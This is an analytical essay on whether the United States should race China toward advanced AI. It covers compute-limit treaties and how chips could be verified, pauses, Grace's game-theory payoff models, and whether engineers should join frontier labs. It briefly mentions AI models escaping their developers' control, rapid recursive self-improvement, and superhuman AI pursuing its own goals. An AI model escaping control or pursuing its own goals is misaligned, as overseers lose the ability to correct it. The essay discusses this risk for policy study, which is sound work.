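The two governments do not trust each other, so an agreement would have to limit something each can check. Algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are harder to hide because few factories can make the best ones and large numbers of them need a lot of power and cooling. Most proposals therefore start with checking where the chips are and what they are being used for.

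*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

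An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in realistic use, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the forbidden total. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, could reach it in under nine hours. So inspectors could leave tiny clusters alone, but would need to know what every large one was being used for.

Satellites can do part of this monitoring, but only roughly. When Epoch AI used them to estimate Horinger's capacity, the upper bound of the estimate was almost four times the lower bound. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

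For that, inspectors need access to the site or to the people who work there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. The methods would also have to keep company and military secrets safe, or neither government would accept them.

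Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in this way, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them. Physical inspection could make up for some of the missing technology if both governments allowed it. A harder problem is that a limit on computation weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some kinds of research, though it is much harder to check what a few dozen scientists are thinking about than to monitor the use of 81,000 chips.

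### Pausing before the talks

If both countries wait for finished verification before either slows down, the dangerous models may already exist by then. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes pausing first, negotiating during the pause, and resuming only if the talks fail, and even then slowly.

This is a bet that a chance of agreement is worth risking the lead. Defenders of the race argument have two good replies. The first is that talks could use up the lead. If America is six months ahead and the talks take four, it may have only two months left when they fail, and a Chinese negotiator who knows this has a reason to stall. A fixed deadline would limit the loss, but the other side would also know how long to hold out.

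The second is that China might cheat. Journalists and investors watch American labs, and employees talk, so the world would soon learn if the labs broke a pause. A Chinese project might stay secret for longer. There is some precedent for such cheating, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a vast secret programme to make them. But large installations are harder to hide. When the Soviet Union built a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in breach of its missile-defence treaty with America, American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow later admitted the breach and tore the station down.

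The risk therefore depends on how far a cheat could get before anyone noticed. Suppose China hid 5,000 H100s, which would draw far less power than a site like Horinger. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale the largest runs had passed by early 2025, would take about 19 months on those chips. That delay would give the other side time to find the site and respond. Better algorithms or starting from a strong existing model would shorten the run, so the estimate is most reassuring early in a pause. The estimate also assumes that inspectors could account for nearly all the other chips, which nobody can do today.

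### Restraint short of a pause

Most of the safety measures under discussion in America would reduce its lead over China much less than a pause would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, estimated that the safety rules then proposed would cost about 1% as much as training a model. If America has ten times China's compute and uses 1% of it on safety, it still has 9.9 times as much as China for everything else.

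The estimate is rough, and it applies to rules that require companies to test their models and disclose the results. A rule that held up each release for three months would burden a lab more through the delay than the expense, though the lab could keep developing its next model in the meantime. The estimate is still a strong argument against politicians who invoke China to oppose any regulation at all. Chip sales could affect the lead many times more than these rules would.

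Anthropic has gone a little further than testing. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and a delay at one company does not stop the others.

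A delay of two or three days cannot give China the lead, but it also gives safety researchers little time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the dangers. To take that long without falling behind, America would have to lengthen its lead considerably or persuade China to slow down too.

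## If China does race, should others race, or join a lab?

Suppose China will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does, and no agreement can stop it. Whether America should race still depends on how likely the technology is to ruin both countries and on what the winner would get.

### When racing pays

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses three simple games to show how much the case for racing depends on the danger. In each, two players own 10 units of value apiece and choose whether to build, which costs 1 unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, even though each player just wastes a unit if both build. In Grace's "suicide race", if either player builds, both lose everything. Nobody who understood that game would build, even if their rival was about to, because building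 would cost a unit and save nothing.

Her safety-or-suicide race lies between these extremes. If anyone builds, there is a probability p that everyone loses everything. If the world survives, the rules of the arms race apply. A lone builder pays 1 unit, then gains 10 if the world survives or loses 10 if it doesn't, which averages 9 − 20p. A player who holds back alone loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the disaster. Grace sets p at 0.5:

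| What happens | Your expected payoff | With p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 − 10p | −6 |
| Only you build | 9 − 20p | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, each player does best by matching the other. If the rival builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. If the rival holds back, holding back gives 0 and building gives −1. This is an assurance game, in which both players hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

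Grace doesn't calculate where one game turns into another, but the thresholds follow from her payoffs. Against a rival who holds back, building pays if 9 − 20p is greater than 0, which means p below 0.45. Against a rival who builds, it pays if −1 − 10p is greater than −10, which means p below 0.9. So:

- **Below 0.45**, the game is an arms race, and building always pays.
- **Between 0.45 and 0.9**, it is an assurance game, and matching the rival pays.
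- **Above 0.9**, building never pays.

In an assurance game, each player has to guess what the other will do. With Grace's payoffs, a government that saw a 50% chance of building ending in catastrophe (p = 0.5) would still do better to build unless it was more than 80% sure that its rival would hold back. This strengthens the case for racing, but it also shows how valuable good verification would be.

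Grace says she invented the payoffs, so the 45% threshold is not a fact about AI. She counts extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction were a loss of 100 units and losing to the rival were still a loss of 10, the game would stop being an arms race once the risk passed about 8%, instead of 45%. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger once the first has started.

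Many experts' estimates of the risk fall between 8% and 45%. Grace reported in TIME that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she surveyed in 2022 thought there was at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. If the risk is 12% and extinction is only as bad as defeat, America should build regardless of what China does. But if extinction is ten times worse than defeat, America should hold back as long as China does too. So people who agree on the risk can still disagree about racing if they differ on how much worse extinction would be than defeat.

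The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in which it matters who builds superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing is the better choice if the rival is going to rush, but it adds 40 percentage points of risk if the rival holds back. Carlsmith adds that each project may also bring dangers of its own, in which case holding back could be best even against a rival who rushes.

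He also warns that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will build whatever others do, and won't want an agreement either. Suppose Beijing puts p at 0.1 and Washington puts it at 0.5. Beijing expects to gain 7 by building alone, so it builds, and Washington is then better off building too. On these payoffs the defenders are right that a country should race if its rival is certain to. But Washington would do better still if it could persuade Beijing that the danger was real.

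### Going slowly against a rival who races

Grace also built a more detailed spreadsheet model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. A side that puts more into capabilities is more likely to build AGI first, and each side's safety work partly protects the other.

One of her examples sounds like a clear case for racing. AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is putting everything into capabilities. You have a 50% chance of winning if you do the same, and no chance if you put everything into safety. A win for the rival would also be worse than a win for you, because the rival has a 5% chance of spoiling the future even if its AI is safe.

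In the model you should still put everything into safety, because half of your safety work carries over to the rival. If the risk falls in proportion, the chance of doom drops from 7% to 3.5%, and the chance of a mediocre future also halves. But you give up a 50% chance of winning to a rival with a 5% chance of spoiling things, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by about 2.5 percentage points. Grace has little confidence in her own models, and concludes only that it is far from obvious whether a country in this position should speed up or slow down.

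The example fails if the rival ignores the safety work, since you would then give up winning and get nothing in return. Defenders have some reason to expect the rival to ignore it, because few Chinese labs publish safety tests. But no developer wants a model that escapes its control, so a Chinese lab would have a selfish reason to copy a cheap method that worked. It would be less likely to copy one that made its models slower or more expensive.

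Defenders can also object that p is not fixed because, as Amodei argues, the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. Using a single p for every builder does ignore this. But racing leaves less time for care, so a careful developer who races loses some of the advantage that was supposed to justify racing.

The other main reply is that Chinese control of the future would be far worse than American control. Grace already concedes a great deal to this view in her simple games, which count defeat as being as bad as the end of the world. She thinks almost any people with a vast intelligence at their command would have a similar chance of creating a good future. Friends of hers answer that foolish or cruel rulers could use AI to make their present values permanent. Their worry seems reasonable about an authoritarian state, but it justifies racing only if the race leaves somebody in control.

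*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) uses an image to show that people can be racing even if racing isn't worthwhile. Several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates, each hurrying to get such a prize before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The other cities are hurrying because they hope for treasure, which is no evidence that the horses contain it. Grace points out that people cite the race as a reason to impose risks on everyone else and to give up on agreements, and that both make sense only if racing is worthwhile.

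A defender of the race argument could reply that a city without a horse may fall to a neighbour whose horse did contain treasure. That is a real danger, and how seriously to take it depends on how much power the treasure would bring.

### What the winner would get

The 10 units that a lone builder takes in Grace's games represent a decisive strategic advantage, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014. In a 2025 analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that people tend to run together when they argue for racing to such an advantage:

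1. AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for America to get one first.
3. America can get one soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing is America's best option even after its rivals respond.

Mateusz doubts the third claim most. America was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have driven away outsiders who tried to make contact. Being far stronger does not by itself let a country impose its will by means it would find morally acceptable.

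The examples are limited, because no government has tried very hard to conquer North Sentinel, and a superintelligence might find means of persuasion or sabotage that no army has had. But China has nuclear weapons and a huge industrial economy, so America would need a much greater advantage over China than it had over Iraq.

Grace's risk thresholds also fall if the prize is smaller. If a lone builder took only 3 units from the other, the arms race would end at a risk of about 15% instead of 45%, and building would no longer be worthwhile at all above 67%.

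A lead of a few months could still become decisive if AI began to improve its successors very quickly, a process called recursive self-improvement. Mateusz thinks we know too little about this process to count on it. Nobody can rule it out, and AI is already helping to build its successors. But racing would also be most dangerous in this case, because if each generation of models built the next within weeks, people would have very little time to check whether any of them was safe.

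Racing could also leave both countries worse off if neither ever gained a decisive advantage. Mateusz describes a stand-off like the Cold War, with proxy wars and AI close to the control of nuclear weapons. Before such a stand-off, a government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent control would have a reason to attack first. Talk of total victory adds to this danger by encouraging that belief, even if total victory is impossible.

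### From a country's race to one person's job

Even if America should race, it doesn't follow that any particular engineer should join a frontier lab. People who take such jobs often give two conflicting reasons. They say that somebody else would take the job anyway, so accepting it does no harm, and that their work helps the better side win. But joining adds to America's lead only if the engineer is better than the next candidate, and in that case it also speeds up the technology that the engineer is uneasy about.

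Only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence, according to Rob Wiblin (2026) in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*. If there are 3,000 of them and progress depends entirely on their number, a year of work by one average expert would bring advanced AI roughly three hours closer. If the next candidate would have done the job 80% as well, accepting it would bring advanced AI only about 35 minutes closer. America's lead would grow by less than that, because Chinese labs learn from American models through distillation, but safety researchers everywhere would lose the full 35 minutes.

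An exceptional researcher may matter far more than an average one, but that increases both the benefit to the lead and the time lost. If an engineer discounts the harm of taking the job because someone else would do it anyway, the good has to be discounted for the same reason.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin works, does not find the replaceability argument very strong. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) points out that a job offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. If the work is harmful, doing it better than the next candidate makes things worse. 80,000 Hours adds that common-sense morality gives you a strong reason not to do harmful work yourself, even if somebody else would do it.

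### Values and influence inside a lab

The best answer to this dilemma is that a lab may be able to replace a person's skill but not their values. The next candidate may write the same code but never object to a reckless release. Amodei's "race to the top" applies the same idea to a whole company, which influences others through example and competition for staff. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

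There is some evidence that one lab can raise safety standards at others. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar policies within a year. Amodei admits, however, that a leading company not only has more influence on others' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

Competition can also lead a careful company to give up a safety commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. This is the race argument applied to American competitors as well as to China.

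Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended working there in a 2025 interview with Wiblin. He said many of the people building AI have no wish to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome that but thinks the loss of their influence would outweigh it, because inside a frontier lab they can develop cheap safety methods for others to copy and show regulators what is practical. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, as the interview discloses.

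If he is right that leaving would slow AI only slightly, staying can't add much to America's lead either. His case for joining therefore depends on influence, and hardly at all on the race with China.

Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no company has an adequate plan to make superintelligence safe. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that somebody else otherwise would. But he doesn't think this argument settles whether to take a job at a lab, because one person's work can do good even inside a company that does harm. He joined to help decide how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake.

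Grace is sceptical about influencing labs from inside, because if the danger is that superhuman AI will pursue its own goals, the feelings of the people who switch it on matter little. She suspects that people overrate having someone with their own values in the room, though she would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

Grace also asks who "we" are in "if we don't build it". The word may mean the United States, one company, or people who worry about AI safety, and their interests may differ. Researchers and investors may gain fame and money if their company beats its competitors, but it makes little difference to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft. A worried engineer can also work with people outside their own country or company. Grace once wrote to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied.

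### A researcher who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. In a statement on X, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly", so they feel they must build the technology themselves. He called this a gamble that no private company should take. He asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

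Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He has stayed at the company. Two colleagues can share the same fear, yet one leaves and the other stays because they disagree about whether staying helps.

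Leaving a lab can also influence it. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 172 million views within nine days. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis backed it the same day. The order of events doesn't show that Coxon caused any of this, since the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the industry and Amodei had signed a call for a coordinated slowdown in July. But Coxon's years in pretraining made his warning hard to dismiss, and he could not have spoken so freely while keeping his job.

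### Which job

80,000 Hours estimates that the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs speed up progress toward more powerful AI, including jobs in sales, fundraising and communications as well as research on larger models. Its rule of thumb, which allows exceptions, is to avoid work that has acceleration as a primary effect. It recommends avoiding most such jobs unless you trust the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed.

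Safety jobs are a better choice for someone worried about the risks, but they can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made them far more useful, which probably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues more pessimistically that one more researcher is unlikely to improve a lab's odds much, and that a contract may stop them from taking important safety discoveries elsewhere.

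Security jobs are the best fit for people who are worried about China. Someone who stops thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, protects America's lead without making the next model more powerful. 80,000 Hours guesses that this work is beneficial no matter how responsible the company is. So an engineer who joins a capabilities team because of China should have a reason for not choosing security or a government job enforcing export controls.

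80,000 Hours also advises people who join to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to leave, since high pay and shares can make it hard to quit. Companies have also steered some applicants for safety posts toward other work. The organisation's newer guide, *What should you do next?*, tells people already at frontier labs that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees challenged the company over its political activities and won some commitments. Jade Leung left and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left and founded the AI Futures Project.
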